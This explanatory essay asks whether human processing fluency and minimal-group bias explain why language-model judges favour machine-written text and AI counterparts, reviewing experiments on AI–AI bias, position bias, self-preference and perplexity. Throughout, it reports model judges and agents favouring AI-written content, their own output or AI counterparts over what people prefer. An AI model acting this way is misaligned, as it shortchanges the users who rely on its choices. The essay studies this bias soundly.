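# Human fluency and minimal-group effects as analogies for AI favoritism toward machines

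## What needs explaining, and what a good analogy must show

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict the next piece of a text from a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further to bring its answers closer to what people prefer, and the resulting models run inside assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People now use these models for decisions that mostly involve reading and choosing, such as which product to buy, which paper to read or which applicant to interview. A model judge is a language model that someone asks to compare or score texts, products or candidates.

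In several experiments, language models acting as judges have picked machine-written text more often than people do. Models have also reportedly treated other AI agents as members of their own group. Two findings from psychology suggest possible explanations. People tend to like and believe things that are easy to perceive, understand or recall, a quality called processing fluency. People also favor members of their own group even when the group exists only because an experimenter handed out meaningless labels, which is known as the minimal-group effect. Models may similarly favor machine-written text because it is easy for them to process, or because it comes from their own group. Either explanation could correctly predict which choices models make without identifying the cause.

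### Favoring the text and favoring the author

A shopping assistant shows content favoritism if it recommends products with machine-written advertisements more often than a stated baseline warrants, without being told who wrote them. Counterpart favoritism is treating an agent better because it is an AI, or because the model believes it is, as when a negotiating agent offers a better price to a counterpart because it introduces itself as an AI. Fluency may explain content favoritism, and group membership may explain counterpart favoritism.

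A label effect is a change in a decision that comes from naming an author or group while everything else stays the same. It can occur without content favoritism. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose between a literary passage by an AI and one by a person. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 49.7% of the time, so they showed almost no content favoritism. Correct labels ("AI-authored", "Human-authored") lowered that rate to 39.6%, and swapped labels raised it to 62.7%, so the label effect disfavored AI. When the AI author was described as "an award-winning AI", the rate was 41.0%, barely higher than with the plain correct labels.

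Leaving off the label used to be a fairly safe way to keep authorship from affecting a model's decision, but it's less safe now. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written the prose of a document. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 55% right, close to chance, while Claude Fable 5.2 got 94%. A model that can identify an author when asked doesn't necessarily do so during another task, such as choosing a kettle. But an experimenter working with a 2026 model can no longer assume that omitting the label hides the author, so some apparent content favoritism could be counterpart favoritism based on an inferred label.

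Both kinds differ from enthusiasm for AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one raised a model's salary prediction by about 10%, with the other job details fixed. That bias concerns a field of work, and gives little evidence of how a model treats AI-written text or an AI counterpart.

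### The experiments of Laurito and colleagues

The main evidence for content favoritism comes from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted the design of hiring discrimination studies, in which employers receive identical applications under names that suggest different ethnic origins, but they varied prose style instead of names. They collected human-written texts for 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, then had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) write a competing text for each item.

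The comparison is meaningful only if the facts stay the same while the prose changes, and the design ensures this better for some items than for others. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, leaving out the flavor text, and the writing model worked from that list and the title. For papers, the writing model received everything except the abstract. For films, it received only the title and year, so it had to supply the plot from what it had learned in training.

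The same five models then acted as judges. Each read two texts about the same item and recommended one. The items were products from a marketplace, papers for a literature review, and films to buy. A second query extracted the choice from each answer, and the count excluded answers without a clear choice. The models judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, also chose between the human texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing which was which.

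These are the rates in the version that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2025 (a 2024 preprint has slightly different ones), with the gap added by subtraction:

| Item | Writer of the machine text | People chose the machine text | Models chose the machine text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
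| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

### Bias compared with what

Choosing the machine-written advertisement 89% of the time isn't a bias on its own. If those advertisements signaled better products, a good judge would choose them most of the time. An even split would be the right baseline only if the two texts were equally good, which nobody had established. So Laurito and colleagues used people as the baseline. They treated human preference as a plausible upper limit on the real information the style carries, and counted only model preference above that limit as bias. By that standard the product result is striking, because people and models leaned in opposite directions. The film result with GPT-3.5 shows no bias, even though models chose the machine text more than half the time.

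The human evidence comes from only six people per kind of item, and the researchers call it a preliminary check. A 53-point gap would probably still appear in a larger sample, but a 12-point gap might not.

Researchers also disagree about whether people are the right standard of comparison. In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that human-written text, especially by amateurs, may be less polished even when its substance is the same, and that models trained to emulate effective communication may be rewarding effectiveness. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that online sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions and that academics put real work into abstracts. More importantly, they argued that "effective" has to mean effective for somebody. If machine-written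 advertisements work on models but not on people, that is the problem they set out to measure.

The reply seems right for products, where the assistant is supposed to choose for a person who would have preferred the other advertisement. It's weaker for papers, because whether a paper belongs in a literature review depends on its contents, and a reader's taste in abstracts is a rough guide to those.

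The abstracts are also harder to interpret because people liked the machine-written ones too, at least GPT-4's. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters likewise tended to prefer model-paraphrased scientific text for clarity and excitement, though they split over which version seemed trustworthy or authentic. Readers therefore share some of the models' preference for machine-written abstracts, and only the remaining 11 to 17 points might be bias. The researchers also had to intervene on length, because the models' abstracts were initially two or three times as long as the human ones.

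Promotional language is a confound specific to the product comparisons. At least one of the prompts the project tried was for an advertising description that would attract buyers. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how five models choose among software tools. All five favored sales copy over a neutral description, and they gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise. Human sellers write sales copy too, so this can't fully explain the product gap. But if people discount promotional language and models don't, the gap could be large even if machine authorship, or machine style in general, contributes little to it. Nobody seems to have tested that on these product pairs.

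### The pull of the first option

Many models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Llama picked the first text 73% of the time in the product experiment, as did GPT-4 in the film experiment. On the paper abstracts, the rates ranged from 40% to 58%.

Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from creating a preference for machine text. It doesn't stop the habit from hiding one. Let *p* be the share of comparisons that a model settles by position alone, and *s* the share of the remaining comparisons in which it picks the machine text. The comparisons it settles by position split evenly once the order has been swapped, so

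observed share = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × *s*.

Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first option in 80% of cases and picks the machine text in 90% of the rest. If the machine text comes first half the time, its observed share is 0.40 + 0.18, or 58%, which looks like a mild preference even though the model strongly favors machine text when it isn't choosing by position. Choosing by position always pulls the share toward 50%, so where the table shows models above 50%, their preference was probably stronger in the comparisons they decided on the text itself.

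The strength of position bias varies widely between models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found 27 runs in the experiments' public records that noted which position the model chose. The rate of choosing the first text ranged from 11% to 92%, so some models strongly favored the second. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. Removing those items changed the share of machine text chosen by 14.5 points on average and by as much as 42. People seem less affected by order, which shifted human choices by only about 4 points in the shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). Any single percentage from one model on one kind of item deserves caution.

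### One's own text, or any machine's

Since the same five models wrote and judged, the data can also show whether each model liked its own prose best. Self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to rate its own output above equally good output from others, is a neighboring worry that Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, have pursued with résumés. Żatuchin removed the general appeal of each writer and the general leaning of each judge, and looked at what was left where writer and judge coincided. The own-model advantage came to 1.9 points across the three experiments, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A true advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up. Meanwhile all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. (Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that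 the question bears on its business. The counts are public.)

Fluency can explain the favoritism only if AI judges process one another's prose about as easily as their own, which is conceivable for systems trained on similar text. For group membership to explain it, the group has to be something like "machines", and a judge would have to detect membership from style.

All five models date from before 2025, and no one appears to have published a direct rerun on current ones. The closest recent studies disagree. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model judge shown only the text strongly preferred machine-written stories, and that its scores differed from human raters' on all 11 dimensions of creativity. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts preferred human-written literature reviews in 77% of decisive matches,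 and the rankings from ordinary model judges matched the experts' only loosely (a rank correlation of about 0.47). This is evidence that the model judges have poor judgment, but not necessarily that they favor machines.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found no favoritism toward machines relative to a human baseline. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models judged pairs of summaries, and the human summaries won 70% to 95% of the pairings. Human raters comparing the same sources preferred the human summaries 66% to 90% of the time. The study excluded each model's verdict on its own summary and asked for separate scores on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, whereas Laurito and colleagues asked only for a recommendation. Newer models may therefore have lost the bias, the scoring scheme may have suppressed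 it, or summaries may never have triggered it. Content favoritism is well supported for some older models on some tasks, especially product descriptions, but the evidence doesn't show that it is a fixed property of language models.

### Four questions for an analogy

Saying that models favor machine text "because of fluency" or "because of in-group bias" (favoring the group one belongs to) bundles together several claims, which can be true or false separately:

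- Pattern: do models make the same kind of choices as people, in matching circumstances?
- Cue: does the same kind of thing set the choice off? For minimal groups that would be a bare label. For fluency it would be something that makes a text easy to process.
- Process: does something similar happen between the cue and the choice? A person may take a feeling of ease for a sign of truth or quality. A model might have a counterpart to that, or only a learned association between certain phrasings and good marks.
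- Remedy: do the measures that reduce the bias in people also reduce it in models?

A matching pattern is weak evidence on its own, because many causes produce it. A preference for sales talk would produce much the same product results as a fluency effect. A matching remedy can also mislead. Hiding the author's name stops a label effect whatever its cause, so we learn almost nothing about the underlying process when it works. We learn more from remedies, such as a warning, that leave the cue in place and try to change how the judge handles it.

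### Copied biases and homegrown ones

The process question is more complicated for models than for people, because models learn from human writing, which is full of human bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models (those without the second stage of training) wrote more positively about the in-group and more negatively about the out-group, much as people do. The simplest explanation is that people write this way and the models reproduce it. A bias copied this way can match the human pattern very closely even if nothing like the human process runs inside the model.

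A preference for machine-written text is harder to explain as copying. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) uses it as an example of a bias that training data is unlikely to contain. The product experiment supports this, since people in it preferred the human-written advertisements. But a model could still learn the preference indirectly. Human writing, and the human ratings used in the second stage of training, may link polished prose with quality, and the model could then apply that link further than people would. Laurito and colleagues also raise the possibility that machine prose lacks the markers of marginalized social groups that sometimes appear in human prose. If so, an ordinary prejudice against those groups would look like a preference for machines.

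In both cases the model picks up a bias from people and applies it to a new target. The strong form of the fluency analogy requires a preference that arises from how the model itself processes text. One way to distinguish the two is to find texts that are easy for a model and hard for people, or the reverse. A preference picked up from people should favor texts that people find polished or respectable, while one that arises from the model's own processing should favor texts that are predictable to that particular model (usually measured by perplexity), even where human readers would disagree.

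## Why people like and believe what is easy to process

Processing fluency can mean either the ease of processing something or the feeling of that ease. Researchers can measure the ease by how fast people respond. The feeling is harder to measure, and psychologists still disagree about whether fluency can affect people's judgment without it.

Many things make a stimulus easier to process. People process something faster when they have encountered it before. Sharp, high-contrast print is easier to read than faint print, a chair that looks like most other chairs is easier to recognize than an unusual one, and simple words take less work than rare ones. Newman and colleagues (2014) found that people even judged claims to be truer when the person supposedly making them had a name that was easy to pronounce.

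Some of this ease is informative. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve more belief, while the color of the print can make a sentence easier to read but has no bearing on whether it is true. People are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source, so they tend to give both kinds of ease the same weight.

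### Repetition and liking

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that encountering a thing repeatedly is enough to make people like it more, which is now called the mere-exposure effect. Some of his evidence was correlational. He asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favorable meaning, and in 126 of the pairs they chose the word that was more common in print. But such correlations don't show what causes what. People may like roses because there are so many of them, or gardeners may grow so many because people like them.

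So he ran experiments in which he controlled the exposure. In the first, 72 people learned to pronounce invented seven-letter words, which he passed off as Turkish. They saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, for about two seconds each time. He then told them the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was, from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). They also rated two words they had never seen. Different people saw a given word different numbers of times, so differences in how pleasant the words sounded couldn't explain the result. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least 5 times than from people who had seen them at most twice.

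Zajonc thought ease of pronunciation might be a flaw in this experiment. People had said the words aloud, so they might have preferred the frequent ones only because those had become easier to say. When he asked another group how easy the words were to pronounce, their answers correlated at 0.46 with the ratings of goodness. He therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that nobody could pronounce, and 11 of the 12 again got better ratings after more showings. When he used yearbook photographs of men and asked people how much they might like each man, the effect appeared for 9 of 12. These versions ruled out ease of pronunciation, but Zajonc acknowledged that a shape also becomes easier to recognize with practice.

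The gains from repeated exposure shrink quickly. In Zajonc's data, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from one showing to two mattered about as much as going from five to ten. He used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. Readers have already seen those words thousands of times, so ten more encounters add almost nothing.

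Liking can fall with enough repetition. Montoya and colleagues (2017) combined 268 exposure curves from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise and then decline, at least for visual material. They didn't find this pattern for sounds overall, though it can appear with music. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner found that when people listened closely, their liking for the most realistic pieces rose and then fell with repeated hearings, while people who heard the music only incidentally liked it more the more often they had heard it.

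Fluency alone does not easily explain the decline, because an image should not become harder to process on its fortieth showing. People probably also get bored, or stop noticing the ease because they have come to expect it. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing model adequately explained the curves.

The effect also doesn't appear every time. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that tested for it with faces and didn't find it. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face, though Zajonc evidently found the effect despite any such reluctance.

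### Repetition and belief

Repetition also makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave college students 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other 40 were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, with increases for both true and false statements. Ratings for the new statements didn't change.

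The researchers had picked facts that few students would know, but the effect can also occur when people know the correct answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed people statements such as the claim that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made such claims more believable even to people who could correctly name the skirt when asked.

Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies in the first meta-analysis of the effect. They found a difference of about half a standard deviation between ratings of repeated and new statements in the same session, and of 0.39 standard deviations between ratings of the same statements before and after repetition.

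A much larger analysis now exists. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Most of the studies also raised some methodological concerns, mainly because the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, but the better studies didn't give clearly different results. The effect is therefore small and fairly secure, though it varies a good deal with the circumstances:

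| Condition | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Repeated in different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| Read passively the first time | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
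| Read for an unrelated task the first time | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Judged for truth the first time | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |

When Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, repetition still had a smaller effect on headlines than on ordinary statements, and judging truth at the first reading still made a large difference. The gaps between true and false statements and between exact and reworded repetition disappeared. So there is no good evidence that rewording a claim makes it more persuasive. But people clearly don't need to see the same words twice for repetition to work, so what gets easier must include grasping the meaning.

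The effect of judging a statement's truth early suggests that people who check it against what they know rely less afterward on how easy it is to process. This protection seems to wear off after about two days. Some claims are too far-fetched for repetition to reliably make them more believable.

Belief may keep rising with repetition for longer than liking does. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In both, the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them.

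### Separating ease from repetition

Repetition does more than make a statement easier to process, so none of these results proves that fluency is the cause. *Illusory implications* describes a proposal by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that people believe any idea when they first consider it and have to reject it afterward to stop believing it. On that view, someone who reads a statement in passing may never reject it. *That's just like, your opinion, man* presents another alternative to the fluency account, the referential theory. It holds that a statement seems true when the things it mentions are linked coherently in memory, and that repetition strengthens those links. This could work alongside fluency, since well-linked material is also easier to process.

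To separate ease from these other effects, an experimenter has to make a statement easier to process without repeating it. Reber and Schwarz (1999) did this by varying print contrast, showing people statements like "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, which is chance level, and the easy ones more often. All the statements were new to the readers, so neither stronger links in memory nor leftover belief from an earlier reading can explain the difference. Ease is the simplest explanation that covers contrast, repetition and pronounceable names, though contrast could conceivably affect belief in some other way, such as by making a statement look more official.

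### From ease to judgment

In the standard explanation, four things happen in order:

1. A person processes something easily, perhaps because it is familiar or clearly printed.
2. The ease feels mildly pleasant.
3. The person doesn't notice where the feeling came from.
4. The person takes the feeling as a response to the thing itself, and so as a sign of liking when the question is about liking, or of truth when the question is about truth.

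Psychologists call the mistake in the last two steps misattribution. The evidence for the steps is uneven.

Repetition almost certainly makes processing easier. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) had 75 students sort statements by topic and then judge the truth of repeated and new ones, some after ten minutes and others after a week. The students judged repeated statements faster than new ones, but this advantage was much smaller after a week.

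The evidence that ease feels good comes largely from recordings of facial muscles. Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle activity too slight to see. Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001) recorded this activity while people looked at pictures, and found that those that were easier to perceive produced more activity in the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth in a smile. People also judged those pictures more favorably.

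Stump and colleagues recorded the same muscle and found no such increase with repeated statements. If anything, its activity fell slightly. After ten minutes, however, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown was more relaxed for repeated statements than for new ones. That muscle responds to mental effort as well as unpleasant feelings, so the result might mean only that the students were working less hard. The difference also seemed to come more from new statements being difficult than from repeated ones being easy.

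Zajonc thought that mere exposure increases liking because unfamiliar things provoke a faint fear or uncertainty, which fades when nothing bad happens. His explanation did not depend on people enjoying ease. When he measured how well people's skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal, the response to invented words dropped over the first seven or eight showings. People might therefore favor an easy item over a hard one because ease is pleasant or because difficulty is unpleasant.

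It's less clear how much of the effect on belief comes from any such feeling. In Stump and colleagues' experiment, the odds of a "true" answer after ten minutes were 2.52 times as high for repeated statements as for new ones. Accounting for facial muscle activity lowered the figure only to 2.46. Their analysis found that the frown muscle carried part of the effect, but apparently a small part. After a week, repetition no longer measurably changed the students' faces, but the odds were still 1.38 times as high. Either the electrodes missed a weak feeling, or repetition can make a statement more believable without one.

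An earlier experiment by the same group, which Stump and colleagues describe, gives better evidence that the feeling matters. The researchers gave some participants an irrelevant explanation for any changes in their feelings during the session, and these participants showed a significantly smaller illusory truth effect. The explanation should have made no difference if the feeling had played no part in their judgments.

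That result also supports the idea that people must overlook the source of the ease. *The Trajectory of Truth* likewise predicts that if repetition is conspicuous, people may recognize it as the reason a statement feels easy and stop counting the ease as evidence. Other research has found a weaker effect when people trace a repeated statement back to the experiment. But the students in the facial-muscle experiment showed a stronger effect after ten minutes, when they should have remembered the statements best, than after a week. Evidently, people can remember a sentence without recognizing that the memory makes it feel true. Some psychologists even think noticing a repetition adds to belief, because people trust what they think they have read before.

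The meaning people attach to ease of processing seems to be partly learned. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which people came to associate ease with falsehood. Repeated statements then seemed less true to them, reversing the usual illusory truth effect. This reversal would be hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to believe whatever is pleasant.

### Effects without awareness

Zajonc later argued that preferences can form without conscious thought. In an experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), people saw images so briefly that they couldn't tell them from new ones afterward. They still tended to prefer the images they had seen. They can't have reasoned that an image was good because it was familiar, since they didn't know which images were familiar.

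The experiment shows that fluency can work without conscious recognition, but it doesn't settle whether fluency can work without a conscious feeling of ease. A person may fail to recognize an image and still find it slightly easier or more pleasant to look at the second time. Hiding the exposure should make misattribution likely, because the person can't tell where the ease comes from.

Researchers played one of two tones to chicks that were still in the egg, and after hatching, the chicks chose the tone they had heard. A newly hatched chick seems unlikely to notice a feeling of ease and mistake its source. Exposure can apparently change preferences in a simpler way, such as through the fading of fear that Zajonc described, and this may explain some of the effect in humans.

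Thinking more about an item during exposure also seems to increase the effect. In the six experiments in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, which used letters, invented words and abstract images, liking rose more when people mentally rehearsed what they saw than when they didn't. The paper considers this incompatible with the explanation that people mistake ease of processing for liking. This conclusion may be too strong, since rehearsal presumably makes an item easier to process. But rehearsal should also make people more aware that they have seen the item before, and under that explanation they should then discount the ease. Overall, there is much better evidence that ease affects judgment than that a feeling connects the two.

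### Contrast with something harder

Fluency appears to work by comparison. According to Stump and colleagues, Dechêne's group found an illusory truth effect only when people saw repeated and new statements mixed together. In a list of only repeated statements, all are about equally easy to process, so none stands out. Some psychologists explain the mere exposure effect in a similar way, proposing that frequently shown items attract more attention than their competitors.

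The contrast may not be essential. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that showed everyone both repeated and new statements and studies that showed them to separate groups. But they had only five results from studies with separate groups, with an average effect of 0.17 and an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so the effect could have been absent or larger than usual. If contrast does matter, fluency should have a relatively strong influence when people or models choose between two texts side by side, as they did in Laurito and colleagues' experiments.

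The popular claim that making text harder to read improves people's reasoning has not held up. The idea was that if ease leads people to accept things uncritically, difficulty might make them think harder. In a small 2007 experiment, people did better on mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers when the puzzles were in a hard-to-read font. Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the data from that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font had no effect on how many puzzles people solved. This doesn't undermine the findings on liking and belief, which don't depend on difficulty improving reasoning, but it does show that a striking result from one small fluency experiment can be misleading.

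### When ease is a good guide to truth

Reber and Unkelbach have argued that it is often reasonable to believe something because it is easy to process. Their argument assumes that most statements people encounter are true. If so, a statement that feels easy because a person has seen or heard it before is more likely to be true than one that feels new.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there are equally many true and false statements that someone might be asked about, and that the person has already met a share *t* of the true ones and a share *f* of the false ones. If the person can tell which statements are familiar but knows nothing else about them, then

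chance that a familiar statement is true = *t* / (*t* + *f*).

If half of a set of statements are true, and a person has encountered 40% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, a familiar statement has an 80% chance of being true. A statement picked at random has a 50% chance, so familiarity is a useful guide. It is useless if the person has encountered equal shares of both, and misleading if they have encountered a larger share of the false ones.

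A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so, as *That's just like, your opinion, man* notes, people are likely to hear the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Someone who hears ten different wrong heights for a mountain once each and the right height ten times will find the right one most familiar, even though half of what they heard was wrong. Hassan and Barber suggest that people learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because the two often go together, which fits the finding that contrary experience can reverse the habit.

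In the usual laboratory experiment, however, researchers repeat false statements as readily as true ones. This removes the connection between familiarity and truth, so judging claims by their familiarity, which works well elsewhere, produces mistakes. An advertiser or propagandist who repeats a claim does much the same thing. Hearing a claim from five people who checked it separately is good evidence for it, while hearing it five times from one of them also makes it familiar but is hardly better evidence than hearing it once.

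Reber and Unkelbach's condition, that most statements people meet are true, can justify using ease of processing to judge truth only when the ease comes from having met the statement before. It doesn't justify believing a sentence because it is printed in dark ink or because a skilled copywriter made it pleasant to read.

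## Perplexity as a measure of what is familiar to a model

Psychologists can measure how easily people process a text by timing their responses. For a language model, researchers can use the model's predictions. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the actual next word had a high probability, that part of the text was predictable to the model.

### From probabilities to perplexity

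Surprisal turns these probabilities into a scale:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave the word in its context. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A word the model was certain of has a surprisal of zero. The perplexity of a text depends on the average surprisal of its words:

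perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits).

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5, so the perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing each word from 2.8 equally likely ones. If the probabilities are instead 0.25, 0.0625, 0.25 and 0.125, the surprisals are 2, 4, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2.75, and the perplexity is about 6.7.

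Because perplexity uses an average, a long text doesn't score higher just for being long. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many papers use natural logarithms and powers of *e*, which give the same perplexity.

A text's perplexity depends on the model and on the context. "Paris" is improbable after most sentences but very probable after a question about the capital of France. Researchers who study model judges therefore often calculate an answer's perplexity with the question as context. They need the probabilities the judge gives to words it may not have written, and companies with closed models often don't release these.

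### Surprisal and human reading

People tend to read more slowly when a language model assigns the words low probability, which is the main reason to treat perplexity as a rough measure of how hard a text is for a human reader. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) describes earlier studies in which the models that best predicted text also best predicted human reading times.

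Lower perplexity stops predicting a better match to human reading times in large models with a lot of training. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) compared models that differed in size and amount of training text. Most models of contemporary size matched human reading times best after about two billion tokens, and the match worsened with further training. Smaller models that Oh trained from scratch reached a tipping point, after which lower perplexity went with a worse match. Oh attributes this mainly to the huge amount of training text, and developers now train models on trillions of tokens.

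Models also tend to underestimate how much readers slow down. GPT-2, for example, failed to predict the full delay at the main verb of a sentence with several nested clauses. Models with limited access to earlier words better predicted reading times for ordinary English and Japanese text, perhaps because people also lose track of how a long sentence began.

Perplexity therefore shows what is easy for a particular model, and is only a rough guide to what is easy for people. Because of this difference, researchers can test the strong form of the fluency analogy, though perplexity corresponds to ease of processing, not to any feeling of ease.

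### Wataoka and colleagues' test

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether model judges favor predictable text, and whether this explains why some favor their own answers. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two models the same question and choose the better answer. The eight judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and six open models: Koala, Dolly, StableLM, a version of Pythia and two sizes of Vicuna. Each judge compared the answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

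They defined a judge's bias as the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

bias = agreement when people preferred the judge's own answer − agreement when people preferred the other answer.

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 also chose its own answer in 1,852 of them, a rate of 0.945. In the 278 pairs where people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 chose that answer only 118 times, a rate of 0.425. The difference between these rates is its bias score, 0.520, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala also had clear positive scores. The rest were fairly close to zero, and three of them were negative.

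In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer.

A judge can get a high score on this measure without favoring itself. If GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people pick the worse answer one time in ten, they will prefer GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs and the other answer in 18. A perfect judge will agree with them in 81 of the 82 pairs but only 9 of the 18, which gives it a bias score of about 0.49. In the Chatbot Arena data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so much of GPT-4's bias score of 0.520 could come from human error and the real quality of its answers.

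To look for a cause, the researchers calculated how much the two answers in each pair differed in perplexity for the judge. At each level of difference, they compared how often the judge and people chose a given answer. Both Vicuna models, Koala and the Pythia model favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. StableLM showed no clear tendency to favor them, and the paper is inconsistent about Dolly. Judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

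The same four judges were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own when the difference in perplexity was similar. All six open models also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to their own answers than to those of other models. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference comes from a preference for familiar text. On this view, a judge would favor another model's answer just as much as its own if the two were equally predictable.

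But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they had no direct evidence that perplexity explains the bias of GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score. They suggest that an advanced model like GPT-4 may favor answers that follow the policies it learned in training, such as stating its limits before answering. That would be a learned standard of quality, and wouldn't require the model to respond to how easily it processes the text.

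### Tests on newer judges

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, asked whether judge models favor other models from their own family, as when one Llama model judges another. The judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared answers from each pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

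Their method controls for answer quality better than the bias score does. It keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge, for example by checking whether Yi's answers got more support from the Yi judge than from the other three judges. All four families did better with their own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi hardly biased, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Yet both families gained 7.6 points from having their own judge.

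Text from a judge's own family was also much more predictable to the judge, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Before the researchers accounted for this difference, sharing a family with the judge raised the odds of its support by about 35%. Afterward, the increase was only about 12%, a 61% smaller effect on the statistical scale they used.

This fits the fluency account fairly well, but Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share of the bias that predictability causes. Something else might make a family's text both more predictable and more appealing to its judge. They also measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

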